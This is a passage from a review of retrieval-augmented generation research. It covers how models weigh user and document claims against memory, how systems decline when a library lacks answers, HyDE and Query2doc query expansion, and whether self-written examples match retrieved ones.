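Claims can also come from the user. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on multiple-choice questions about common sense and school mathematics. Before each question they inserted a right or wrong claim about the answer, attributed to the user or to a document. Some prompts included a claim from each, and these sometimes conflicted.

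Documents influenced models more than users did in 39 of the 54 model-dataset combinations. The tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant strengthened this preference. Most of the models accepted claims from either source too readily. On average, they corrected a wrong answer 78% to 90% of the time when given a correct claim, but kept a correct answer only 31% to 41% of the time when given a wrong claim.

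The wording of a claim mattered more than whether it was attributed to the user or a document. When claims referred to the details of the question instead of only stating the answer, the models relied less on their own knowledge and hardly distinguished between the two sources. A note in the prompt that a passage comes from a vetted library may therefore do little to make a model favor it over a well-phrased falsehood from elsewhere.

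Li and colleagues made an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model more sceptical by training it on a mixture of right and wrong claims. It then kept its correct answers 67% of the time, up from 18%, but its acceptance of correct claims fell from 92% to 65%. A simpler measure was to instruct the model to use only its own knowledge. In the version that reasons before answering, this raised the rate of keeping correct answers from 45% to 57% without reducing its acceptance of correct claims. These results concern questions that models can mostly work out for themselves, and an instruction to rely on memory would not help with questions about a hospital's internal rules.

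In *Harnessing the Unseen* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026), models more often ignored a conflicting passage and answered from memory as prompts got longer. The study picked questions that a model always answered the same way, gave it a passage that either agreed or conflicted with that answer, and padded the prompt with irrelevant text. As the padding increased, the gap in accuracy between agreeing and conflicting passages grew to as much as 10 points for Llama 3.1 8B. A technique that made the models better at finding facts in long prompts also made them more likely to pick a wrong answer out of the irrelevant text when the prompt contained nothing relevant, even though they knew the right one. Both experiments used two small, old models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

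### When obeying the document is the better rule

Whether a model should trust the document depends on how often the document is right. Suppose memory and document disagree and exactly one of them is correct. Let π be the share of such conflicts in which the document is correct. Let r be the share of correct documents that the model follows, and m the share of its correct memories that it keeps. The model's expected score is

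S = r × π + m × (1 − π)

A model that always follows the document has r = 1 and m = 0, so its score is π. In *ClashEval*, GPT-4o had r = 0.903 and m = 0.327, which gives S = 0.327 + 0.576π. This is higher than π only when π is below about 0.77. For Claude Opus, with r = 0.901 and m = 0.585, the limit is about 0.86. Above these limits, each model would have scored higher by always following the document.

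Vetting a library is therefore useful because it raises π. If an organisation has checked its collection well enough that the document is right in nine conflicts out of ten, always following the document is more accurate than relying on either model's judgment, but this may not hold for a collection of unchecked web pages.

Pham Van and Tran (2026) argue in *Don't Pick a Winner* that any fixed rule scores worse than one that adapts to π, except where the fixed rule is exactly optimal. A fixed rule's score is a straight line in π, as in the formula above, while the best score an adaptive system could achieve is a convex (upward-bending) curve that the line can touch but never rise above. They add that the size of the disagreement between memory and document does not show which is right, so a system needs separate evidence about each, plus an estimate of π. They built such a system, which can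 also decline to answer, and found that its advantage vanished where the model lacked the relevant knowledge.

### When the library has no answer

In the cases so far, the retrieved document has always contained an answer of some kind. If the collection has none, the model can only decline or answer from memory.

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose a test for this situation in *Sufficient Context*. A context is sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The answer doesn't have to be true, so the test can be applied without knowing the right answer, but a false document can pass. Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgments agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 examples. The test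 can detect gaps in a library, but finding errors requires other checks.

On one benchmark of questions that require several facts, the supplied text was insufficient to answer the question 55% of the time. The leading models of 2024 still correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context. Often they had learned the answer in training, but sometimes they guessed the answer to a yes-or-no question or used the text to fill a gap in what they had learned.

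Adding retrieved text also made the models less likely to decline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of the questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped from 100% to 19%, while GPT-4o hardly changed, from 34% to 31%. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context may make models more confident. To counter this, they trained a simple program to decide when a system should decline, based on the sufficiency of the context and the model's stated confidence. Among the questions that Gemini, GPT and Gemma models answered, this raised the share answered correctly by 2% to 10%.

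Counting a correct answer from insufficient context as a success makes sense for a general assistant, but less sense for a product whose customers expect answers from their own documents. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) defines a grounding violation as an answer that the system's collection does not support, even if the answer is true. The paper measures these violations with "knowledge-gap canaries", questions whose answers are verifiably absent from the collection. Any answer to a canary is a grounding violation, so the system should decline to answer.

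Three commercial systems received the same 1,000 documents, one for each of 1,000 short factual questions. Eighteen of the documents turned out not to contain the answer, and those 18 questions became the canaries. Each system answered every question three times, for a total of 54 canary trials per system.

| System | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy when it answered | Declined | Canaries answered |
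|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Gemini 3 Flash) | 96.8% | 97.0% | 0.2% | 98.1% |
| OpenAI (GPT-5.4) | 94.8% | 98.0% | 3.3% | 22.2% |
| CustomGPT.ai (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 86.6% | 97.5% | 11.1% | 16.7% |

The Gemini system answered 53 of the 54 canary trials, although its instructions were to use only the collection and included wording for declining. OpenAI's system had the same instructions. CustomGPT.ai's system had no instruction to decline because the platform did not accept one in that form.

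The researchers' employment at CustomGPT.ai is a reason for caution, but they published their logs, and their own product did not come first on their main score. With only 18 canaries, the difference between the two lower rates is not meaningful, though the gap between either of them and Gemini's is far too large to be chance. The systems ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so they might behave differently with more reasoning, and newer models have since come out.

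### Why accuracy scores hide grounding violations

Gemini has the most grounding violations in the table and also the highest accuracy. Of its 53 canary answers, 33 were factually correct. An ordinary accuracy score counts those as successes, and they added about 1.1 points to Gemini's total. The other 20 were wrong and scored zero, the same as declining to answer. Under this scoring rule, answering from memory instead of declining can raise a system's score but can't lower it.

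Do Rosario and colleagues therefore also used a score that gives 1 point for a correct answer, subtracts 4 for a wrong one, and gives 0 for declining. If a system has a probability p of being right, answering is worth p − 4(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.8. They also subtracted 4 points for any answer to a canary, even a true one. OpenAI's system scored highest at 0.862, followed by Gemini at 0.793 and CustomGPT.ai at 0.767, although the differences between Gemini and the other two were not statistically significant. CustomGPT.ai's system scored lower because it declined many questions that could be answered from the collection. In 89% of those cases its search had returned no citations, so the problem was mainly retrieval.

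Citations do not prevent wrong answers either. Outside the canaries, 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers cited sources, and all of Gemini's had retrieved text attached. The search had usually found related text that was not enough to answer the question, and the model answered anyway.

The questions in this test were about public facts, which a model may well have learned in training. For questions about a company's contracts or a clinic's records, a model's memory would be of little use, and a system that never declines to answer would presumably make up its answers. That is what Do Rosario and colleagues expect, but they did not test it.

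A system that often declines to answer can still be unreliable when it does answer, as Magesh and colleagues found when they tested legal research tools in 2024. Ask Practical Law AI has a smaller and more carefully edited library than Lexis+ AI, and it left far more questions without a supported answer. But of the answers it did support with citations, more than two in five were false or misleading, compared with more than one in five for Lexis+ AI.

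## Is invented text safe if it is used only to search?

Invented text does less harm in a search query than in the prompt, because it isn't passed to the model that writes the answer. It can still lead the search to the wrong documents, especially when the model that generated it was trained on little about the subject. With strong retrievers, adding invented text to the query often makes the results worse.

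### How HyDE and Query2doc work

HyDE relies on the fact that two passages on the same subject usually have closer embeddings than a question and its answer do, particularly if the embedding model never trained on pairs of questions and answers. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, designed it to work in four steps:

1. A language model writes one or more paragraphs that answer the question.
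2. An embedding model turns the question and each paragraph into embeddings, also called vectors.
3. The system averages these vectors.
4. It retrieves the real documents whose vectors are closest to the average, and gives the reader only those.

The search vector v is therefore

v = (f(q) + f(d₁) + … + f(d_N)) / (N + 1)

where q is the question, d₁ to d_N are the invented documents, and f is the embedding model. With one invented document, the question makes up half of the average. With eight, it makes up a ninth.

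*Query2doc* (Wang, Yang and Wei, 2023) combines the texts instead of the vectors. Its prompt contains four examples and the instruction "Write a passage that answers the given query". For BM25, the new query is the question repeated five times, followed by the invented passage. Without the repetition, the passage would outweigh the question because it is much longer. For embeddings, the system joins one copy of the question to the passage and embeds them as a single text.

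Both methods did well in their first tests. The usual measure was nDCG@10, given here out of 100, which is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the first ten results. On a set of 43 web queries, HyDE raised the score of Contriever, an embedding model trained without labelled searches, from 44.5 to 61.3. Query2doc raised BM25 from 51.2 to 66.2 on the same set. With BM25, the invented passage alone scored 48.7, lower than the question alone, so the gain came from combining the passage with the question.

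### Why false details might not matter

Gao and colleagues expected the invented documents to contain false details. They argued that an embedding is too small to hold everything in a passage, so it keeps the general subject and loses many of the specifics. The search then returns real documents, and the reader sees only those. *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026), which describes a biomedical question-answering system, still gives much the same justification for using HyDE.

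In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the model was asked who sings the theme song of the television series *Monk*. It wrote that Randy Newman's "It's a Jungle Out There" had been the theme since the series began in 2002. The song actually became the theme in the second season, in 2003, but the passage that answered the question only named the song and the singer, so the wrong date hardly mattered.

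Larger models still invent many details. *Tracing and Taming Hallucinated Terms via Subsequence-Association Filtering and Breadth-Aware Selection* (2026) measures how often expansions contain hallucinated terms. With HyDE, the rate fell only from 0.64 to 0.57 as the model writing the documents grew from 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. A filter that cut the rate by about a quarter had little effect on ranking quality, so many of those terms were probably harmless.

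The defence is weaker when the error concerns what the user is looking for. If the model had named the wrong singer, the search might have returned accurate pages about somebody else's song, which wouldn't answer the question.

### When the model already knows the evidence

Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, questioned whether these documents are really hypothetical. A model trained on the same Wikipedia pages that a benchmark searches may just be reproducing the evidence, which they call knowledge leakage. The benchmark would then overstate how well the method works on new or obscure facts.

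They tested HyDE and Query2doc with seven models on three fact-checking sets: FEVER (6,666 claims, checked against Wikipedia), SciFact (693 claims, checked against research abstracts) and AVeriTeC (3,563 claims, checked against web documents). After a model wrote a document for a claim, a program removed sentences that only repeated the claim. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the benchmark's own evidence implied any of the remaining sentences. If so, the claim counted as matched, meaning the model had apparently already learned some of the evidence.

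With GPT-4o-mini also writing the documents, 83.5% of FEVER claims were matched. The results with HyDE were:

| Search | Claims | Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever alone | All | 26.8% |
| HyDE | All | 37.3% |
| HyDE | Matched | 40.0% |
| HyDE | Unmatched | 23.4% |

Yoon and colleagues concluded that expansion helped consistently only when the model's document contained some of the evidence. However, they scored the plain retriever only on all the claims together, so the claims whose documents contained no evidence may be harder to find evidence for with or without HyDE.

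Let x be the plain retriever's recall on matched claims and y its recall on unmatched ones. Then

0.835x + 0.165y ≈ 26.8

The published figures are consistent with HyDE either lowering or raising recall on the unmatched claims. If both groups were equally hard, y would be 26.8, and HyDE would have lowered recall on the unmatched claims by 3.4 points. If y were 15, x would be about 29.1, and HyDE would have raised recall by 8.4 points on unmatched claims and 10.9 on matched ones.

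Some unmatched claims look harder to find evidence for. One AVeriTeC claim puts the town of Grand Island in Nebraska, but the evidence is about Grand Island, New York, and that mistake could mislead any search. The FEVER result also varied by model. With four of the seven models, HyDE's recall on unmatched claims was 27.5% to 30.4%, above the plain retriever's overall score.

Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, made the missing comparison on other datasets. They first had Llama 3 8B answer each question, to find out which answers it knew. Then they scored the retriever on known and unknown questions separately, with and without expansion. These are the nDCG@10 scores for Contriever with Query2doc:

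| Dataset | Unknown, question only | Unknown, expanded | Known, question only | Known, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 41.7 | 39.4 | 39.8 | 42.3 |
| TriviaQA | 35.5 | 33.6 | 39.5 | 39.8 |
| MS MARCO | 44.1 | 30.0 | 38.6 | 30.4 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 46.4 | 36.4 | 32.5 | 30.6 |

On three of the four datasets, the plain retriever did better on the unknown questions than on the known ones, so the unknown questions were not harder. Expansion still did worse on the unknown questions in every case. This supports Yoon and colleagues' view that the model's knowledge matters, but it doesn't settle how much HyDE depended on that knowledge in their own tests. With BM25, Query2doc improved results for unknown questions on three of the four datasets, so a lack of knowledge doesn't always make expansion harmful.

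In tests with BM25 on MS MARCO, when the model did not know the answer, expansion helped with "how" questions but not with "what" and "who" questions. Abe and colleagues think this is because answers to "what" and "who" questions often contain proper nouns. BM25 favours rare words, so one wrong name can outweigh several correct common words. Having the model reword the question without trying to answer it never did worse than plain search on either type.

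HyDE's average also relies on the question having a single meaning. Abe and colleagues tested Query2doc on questions about names shared by several people or things. Expansion reduced Contriever's recall@100 from 88.7% to 71.7% when a name had two or three possible meanings, and from 72.8% to 47.3% when it had four or more. Expansion tended to work better for a name's most popular meaning than for its rarer ones. Similarly, a model helping the technician in Leeds might write a document about US gallons, and the search would then favour pages that correctly convert US gallons when the technician needs imperial ones.

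### Why strong retrievers gain less

Weller, Lo and colleagues (2023), in *When do Generative Query and Document Expansions Fail?*, tested eleven expansion methods, twelve datasets and twenty-four retrieval models, though not in every combination. Some of the methods expand the query, some expand the documents, and some do both. Weaker retrievers usually gained from expansion and stronger ones usually lost, as in these nDCG@10 scores for HyDE:

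| Retrieval model | Web queries, alone | Web queries, HyDE | Finance questions, alone | Finance questions, HyDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 38.4 | 57.2 | 14.4 | 18.0 |
| Contriever, trained on labelled searches | 62.3 | 71.6 | 29.6 | 29.3 |
| MonoT5-3B, a large reranker | 71.7 | 67.7 | 45.9 | 31.2 |

A likely reason is that a strong retriever has already learned to match questions with their answers, so HyDE has less to add. The added text can also obscure what the user asked. Weller and colleagues examined 30 cases in which expansion seemed to hurt retrieval. In two, the apparent harm came from relevant documents that nobody had labelled as relevant. In the other 28, the expansion had added irrelevant terms or misleading keywords. For a question about using bitcoins as collateral for a loan, it added "Home Equity Line of Credit", a real type of credit but not what the user had asked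 about, and an irrelevant document containing that phrase rose above the relevant one.

Long queries were a partial exception. In one dataset, where the queries are arguments of about 200 words, HyDE raised MonoT5-3B's score from 42.4 to 58.2. Weller and colleagues attribute such gains to the expansion condensing a long argument into a short summary, which is more like the queries the model was trained on. On another dataset of long queries, HyDE lowered the same model's score by 26.8 points.

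Most of these tests only reordered the 100 documents that BM25 had found with the original question, so expansion could not add documents that BM25 had missed. The pattern did hold, however, in a check with up to 10,000 documents. *AstroGenesis* (2026), which describes an AI research assistant for astrophysics, reports that HyDE brought more of the relevant papers into the candidate pool when a question had several, but pushed the target paper down the ranking when there was only one. The deployed system searches with the original question, but its developers plan to test using HyDE to collect candidates and the original question to rank them.

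*Query Expansion Is More Than Generation* (Sun, 2026) traces much of the harm to how systems combine the invented text with the question. With the embedding model BGE-large, searching with the question alone scored an average of 53.9 over 14 datasets, while searching with only the invented document scored 48.9. A mixture of 85% question and 15% invented document, using the same invented text, scored 54.9. The 48.9 may overstate the harm from HyDE, because the formula at the start of this section also includes the question.

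The mixture is

v = (1 − α) × f(q) + α × f(d)

with α = 0.15 and both vectors scaled to the same length. At this weight, the invented document can turn the search vector by at most about 10 degrees, whatever it contains. Suppose that the question favours one real document and the invented text favours another. The invented text can reverse their order only if its preference is more than 5.7 times as strong (0.85/0.15). With equal weights, it only has to be the stronger of the two. The mixture's gain over the plain search was just one point, so with a good retriever the low weight mainly prevents damage.

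BM25 still benefits more from invented text than from the documents it retrieves itself. Jedidi and Lin (2025) measured its average recall@20 over 14 datasets in *Revisiting Feedback Models for HyDE*. BM25 scored 28.8% with the question alone and 29.5% when they simply added eight documents written by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. It reached 34.7% when they removed words that were common in the collection, kept at most 128 terms in total from the eight documents and gave the question more weight. The same procedure with BM25's own top eight documents, which nobody had checked for relevance, reached 30.4%.

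### Searching with real documents instead

Real documents can work better than invented ones if a model checks their relevance first. Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval with Embeddings from Relevance Feedback*, built a system that does this in three steps:

1. BM25 and Contriever together retrieve 20 documents for the question.
2. A language model, Mistral 7B, marks each document as relevant or not.
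3. The system averages the question's vector with the vectors of the relevant documents, and searches again.

The formula is the same as HyDE's but uses real documents instead of invented ones. If the model finds no relevant documents, the system falls back on another method, such as a plain Contriever search. The table gives average nDCG@10 scores over seven datasets.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
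| First search, BM25 and Contriever combined | 43.8 |
| Second search with all 20 documents, unjudged | 32.8 |
| HyDE | 41.7 |
| HyDE, with the 20 documents in the writer's prompt | 44.9 |
| Second search with only the documents judged relevant | 47.0 |

The judging step accounts for the large difference between the second and last rows. It also requires the model only to recognise a relevant passage, not to answer the question, which should help with private or specialised collections. The system was also 3.8 times as fast as HyDE on average, because the model outputs only one token per document and the document vectors already exist.

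The method depends on the first search finding something relevant. On a set of COVID-19 research questions, a version with no fallback scored 65.0 when the first search used BM25 and 37.3 when it used Contriever. On SciFact, the second search lowered the score from 71.6 to 67.4. HyDE with retrieved documents in the prompt scored about three points higher than the method on the two sets of web queries. Jedidi and colleagues suggest that the model's own knowledge is more useful there because it covers those subjects well.

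### Agents that write their own queries

Research agents search many times while working on one question and usually write out their reasoning before each search. *AgentIR* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses this reasoning to improve the search. In one example, an agent looking for a musician searched for "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric", and a conventional retriever treated this as a search for video game studios. The agent's reasoning was much more specific. It included the musician's award, which earlier searches had identified as a Grammy, and a correct guess that the genre was progressive house.

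Chen and colleagues trained a model, AgentIR-4B, to embed the reasoning together with the query. They tested it on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of questions that can take more than 20 searches to answer. The table shows how often three agents gave the right final answer.

| Agent | Query only | HyDE-style expansion | Query and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | 48.7% | 31.1% | 66.3% |
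| gpt-oss-120B | 47.6% | 32.2% | 67.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 50.5% | 34.9% | 64.7% |

The text in the query doesn't explain all of the differences between the systems' results, because the HyDE-style expansion used its own retriever and AgentIR-4B had extra training on searches by agents. But an agent's reasoning does have an advantage over a HyDE document, which can draw only on the question and the model's weights. The reasoning also includes what the agent found in earlier searches, so it can contain facts that the model never learned, and the agent can drop a guess when the documents it finds contradict it.

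## Are examples written by the model as good as examples taken from a library?

Examples that a model writes can work as well as retrieved ones when the model reliably solves that kind of problem. On harder problems, the model often gets its own examples wrong. A library of checked examples should then have the advantage, but the main experiment on this point did not include one. Many recent models do just as well at mathematics without examples.

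### Choosing exemplars from a library

The simplest way to choose exemplars is at random, but the results then depend on which ones are drawn. When GPT-3 classified film reviews as positive or negative, five random sets of exemplars gave accuracies from 86.9% to 95.8%. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, chose exemplars by similarity instead. They used embeddings to search a library of solved questions, as in ordinary retrieval, and put those most similar to the new question in the prompt with their answers.

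Retrieving 64 exemplars per question with the best embedding model tested gave 41.6% accuracy on Natural Questions, compared with 28.6% for random exemplars. As the library grew from 1,000 to 70,000 questions, accuracy rose with retrieved exemplars but hardly changed with random ones.

Some of the retrieved exemplars contained the fact needed to answer the question. For the question about Zeus's patron city, GPT-3 answered "Athens" when given random exemplars, but gave the expected answer, "Olympia", when a retrieved exemplar mentioned the statue of Zeus at Olympia. Other retrieved exemplars only showed what kind of answer was expected. For the question about where the Dewey decimal system came from, GPT-3 named the Library of Congress when given random exemplars, but named Melvil Dewey when a retrieved exemplar said that the formula for the area of a circle came from Archimedes.

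The most similar exemplar isn't always the most useful one. *In-Context Exemplars as Clues to Retrieving from Large Associative Memory* (Zhao, 2023) tried each candidate as the only exemplar on a sample of solved problems and kept the candidates with the best average scores. When dividing sentences from biomedical articles into grammatical phrases, OpenAI's Codex model scored 63.0 out of 100 with exemplars chosen this way, 58.4 with random ones and 57.4 with the most similar ones. Similarity in meaning is presumably a poor guide here because two sentences about the same protein can have quite different grammar.

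### Analogical prompting

Many tasks have no library of solved problems. In *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners*, Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues (2023) therefore had the model write its own examples, a method they call analogical prompting. The prompt contains the problem and an instruction to "Recall three relevant and distinct problems", explain the solution to each, and then solve the original. The model does all of this in one pass.

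In one example, an airline sets aside three steak and three fish meals for a crew of six and hands them out at random. The task is to find the probability that both pilots get fish. GPT-3.5 first wrote and solved three problems about drawing coloured balls or marbles from a container without putting them back. It then used the same method for the meals and got the right answer, 1/5.

Across several tasks and models, analogical prompting scored 4 points higher on average than the usual prompts, which either told the model to think step by step or gave it a fixed set of exemplars. The gains for GPT-3.5 on mathematics were smaller. Its score rose from 76.7% with fixed exemplars to 77.8% with analogical prompting on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 34.9% to 37.3% on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems.

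They also compared self-written examples with retrieved ones on GSM8K, using four OpenAI models of increasing strength. For each problem, the retrieved examples were the five most similar problems in the GSM8K training set, with their worked solutions.

| Exemplars in the prompt | text-curie-001 | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, told to think step by step | 2% | 6% | 22% | 50% |
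| Five fixed | 2% | 10% | 43% | 54% |
| Five retrieved | 3% | 11% | 47% | 57% |
| Five self-written | 2% | 9% | 48% | 61% |

Self-written exemplars scored 4 points higher with the strongest model and 2 points lower with text-davinci-001. The differences for the other two models are too small to mean much. The prompts for the davinci models also included a demonstration of how to write exemplars, so those results involved some human help.

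Yasunaga and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off. Exemplars from a labelled collection are valid, but the choice is limited to what the collection contains. A model can draw on all of its training and fit its exemplars to the problem, but a weak model may write invalid ones. The explanation is plausible, and GSM8K suits self-generated exemplars well because its problems are elementary and a strong model has been trained on many like them.

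The model can also choose irrelevant problems as examples. For a programming task that required splitting a list of numbers into two parts with the same product, GPT-3.5 tended to write examples about palindromes, which look similar but need a different method. It wrote more suitable examples when it first named the algorithm and wrote a short tutorial on it.

Yasunaga and colleagues checked how often the exemplars were wrong by reading the output for 50 problems the model had solved and 50 it had not.

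| Self-written exemplars | Solved | Not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant and correct | 35 | 28 |
| Relevant, with wrong solutions | 9 | 12 |
| Irrelevant | 6 | 10 |

Wrong exemplars were only slightly more common when the model failed than when it succeeded, and the difference could be chance because there were so few problems. The model often got the right answer after writing a faulty exemplar. It also failed 28 times after writing good ones, most often because the new problem was harder than the exemplars or because the model had copied them too closely.

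### When relevant exemplars do worse

Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant or Random*, tested whether the examples had to be relevant. They kept the analogical prompt but varied the kind of problem GPT-3.5 had to recall: relevant problems, problems that were "N/A" (not applicable) to the question, random mathematics problems, random problems from other subjects, and biology questions such as how photosynthesis works. They used three samples of 500 problems each from GSM8K and MATH, and five tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which involve skills such as logical deduction and ordering events.

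| Self-written exemplars | GSM8K | MATH | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 71.5% | 33.3% | 63.2% |
| N/A | 75.5% | 36.1% | 61.9% |
| Random, same kind of problem | 75.1% | 36.3% | 60.4% |
| Random, other subjects | 76.3% | 34.1% | 56.4% |
| Biology | 75.3% | 34.6% | 61.7% |

Relevant exemplars were the best choice on BIG-Bench Hard and the worst on both mathematics sets. Qin and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 got the relevant mathematics problems wrong more often because they were harder. They checked 50 exemplars of each type by hand for MATH and found that 62% of the relevant ones were correct, compared with 72% of the N/A ones and 86% of the random mathematics problems.

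One of their illustrations shows how this can happen. The question was how many pairs A and B satisfy AAA + BBB = 666 in base 7. The two digits must add up to 6, so there are five pairs. As a relevant exemplar, GPT-3.5 wrote a problem about two three-digit numbers that add up to 777 in an unknown base, and to 888 if one of them is reversed. The task was to find the base, but no base works. Reversing a three-digit number in base b changes it by a multiple of b² − 1. Here the change would have to be 111 in base b, which is b² + b + 1, and that is not a multiple of b² − 1 in any base large enough to have a digit 8. The N/A exemplar for the same question was to solve 2x + 5 = 10.

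In analogical prompting the model writes the exemplars and the solution together, so nobody can correct the exemplars in between. Qin and colleagues therefore copied the finished exemplars into a new prompt and tested three versions of it. One kept GPT-3.5's answers, another used answers by GPT-4, which were mostly correct, and the last used random numbers. These are the scores on MATH:

| Answers in the exemplars | Relevant | N/A | Random mathematics |
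|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's own | 37.0% | 39.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4's | 44.4% | 41.2% | 40.0% |
| Random numbers | 36.0% | 38.0% | 37.8% |

With GPT-4's answers, relevant exemplars went from last place to first, gaining 7.4 points while the other two kinds gained 1.4 and 0.8. Relevance therefore mattered in Qin and colleagues' table once the answers were good, although they conclude that on mathematics the accuracy of the exemplars matters, not their relevance.

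It seems that an example's relevance and correctness both matter, and that a model writing its own examples has to trade one for the other. An example close to a hard problem is usually hard too, so the model is more likely to get it wrong. A checked library can avoid this trade-off because someone has already confirmed the solutions to its hard problems.

### How strong is the evidence for this trade-off?

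The random-number results are evidence against the idea that correct answers were what helped. GPT-4 raised the share of correct relevant exemplars from 62% to nearly 100%, and accuracy rose by 7.4 points, or about 0.2 points for each percentage-point increase in correct exemplars. At that rate, replacing all the answers with random numbers should have lowered accuracy by about 12 points (0.2 × 62). It lowered accuracy by 1 point on MATH for relevant exemplars, and by at most 3.6 points on GSM8K for any type of exemplar.

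So GPT-4's answers probably helped for some reason besides being correct. The exemplars contain explanations as well as final answers, and GPT-4 explains mathematics better than GPT-3.5 does. GPT-3.5 may have used the stronger model's methods, much as LLaMA-2 used medical knowledge from passages written by PMC-LLaMA. Methods would also be most useful when the exemplar is close to the question, which fits the larger gain for relevant exemplars. And if the random numbers replaced only the final answers, the model could still follow the steps before them. An experiment could test whether correctness or GPT-4's methods helped by using only the correct solutions from GPT-3.5 itself.

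The reversal is also small. The scores in this test look like single runs on 500 problems. If so, the lead of 44.4% over 41.2% is a difference of 16 problems. On GSM8K there was no reversal, and with GPT-4's answers all three types scored about 75%. The hand checks also don't fully match the results. Random mathematics exemplars were correct more often than N/A ones, but the scores on MATH were almost the same.

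Relevant exemplars have not scored low in every study. With nearly the same prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 77.8% on GSM8K in Yasunaga and colleagues' tests and 71.5% in Qin and colleagues', though OpenAI updated the model in the meantime and the samples differed. Yasunaga and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 without exemplars, and it scored 75.8%, about the same as Qin and colleagues got with irrelevant ones. This suggests that the irrelevant exemplars probably had little effect and the relevant ones probably did harm in the later study. Qin and colleagues did not test the model without exemplars, so they could not tell whether the irrelevant exemplars helped or the relevant ones did harm.

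They also left out retrieved exemplars because analogical prompting had already outperformed them. That result came from elementary problems, where self-written exemplars are least likely to be wrong, so the case for a library on harder problems is an inference. One of their measurements supports it. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, the model's relevant exemplars for MATH averaged 0.41, while the nearest problems in the training set averaged 0.63 and came with correct solutions.

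Problems with similar wording can require different methods. For the base 7 question, the nearest training problem was to find "the number of ordered pairs" of complex numbers satisfying two equations. Both problems use that phrase, but the solution to the training problem doesn't involve number bases.

In another experiment, Qin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write a few random mathematics problems once, checked them by hand, and used the same ones for every question. This scored 75.7% on GSM8K and 36.8% on MATH, better than generating relevant but unchecked exemplars for each question, and at a lower cost. The difference on GSM8K was larger with Llama 2 70B, at 55.5% against 45.1%. A few minutes of human checking therefore helped these models more than tailoring the exemplars to each question.

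### Do the answers in exemplars have to be right?

For some tasks, examples written by the model are apparently not as good as examples taken from a library. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the labels in examples with random ones, and performance barely dropped in a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. It mattered more that the examples showed the possible labels, typical inputs and the format of an answer.

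A film review with the wrong label still shows that the answer must be "positive" or "negative", and the model has already learned what those words mean. Gao and Gao's nonsense labels had no prior meaning, so swapping them reversed the answers.

Mathematics problems have no short list of possible answers, so their exemplars are useful mainly for the worked steps. We can therefore infer little about the effect of faulty reasoning from classification experiments with random labels, and Qin and colleagues make the same distinction. But both studies found that random final answers hurt performance surprisingly little, so checking only the final answer of each solution may not be enough to make a library useful.

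### Exemplars and newer models

The experiments on analogical prompting used models from 2024 or earlier. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether exemplars still helped newer models, mainly Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and Meta's Llama 3. These models are not trained to think at length before answering, but the researchers prompted them to reason step by step.

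Cheng and colleagues found a flaw in how widely used test programs marked GSM8K answers. The programs took the last number in the output as the answer. Models without exemplars often put their answer in a box, as instructed, and the programs could misread it. Exemplars led the models to finish with a phrase such as "So the answer is", which the programs could read. When Cheng and colleagues corrected the marking, the scores without exemplars rose above those with exemplars, so some of the apparent benefit of exemplars had come from formatting.

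They then retrieved eight solved problems per question from the training sets, using seven selection methods. Most of the stronger models did about the same as with no examples, or worse. The few gains were small, some around 0.2 points. Older or weaker models, such as Llama 2 7B and the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, still improved considerably.

Exemplars with answers by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen2.5-Max, generally beat the traditional ones but rarely beat using no exemplars. Replacing half of the exemplars' text with "XXX" did not noticeably hurt the largest Qwen model's performance in most tests. Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models mostly ignore exemplars in mathematics and follow the instruction. If so, whether an exemplar came from a library hardly matters for these models.

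Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1* that including examples in the prompt consistently lowered their reasoning model's performance, though they give no figures for the effect. They advise users to describe the problem and the output format instead.

In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) also found that examples can lower the accuracy of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It scored 96.0% on MedQA without examples and significantly lower with five. On other medical exams the effect varied, but scores fell on average. The researchers suggest that several similar examples may have confused the model.

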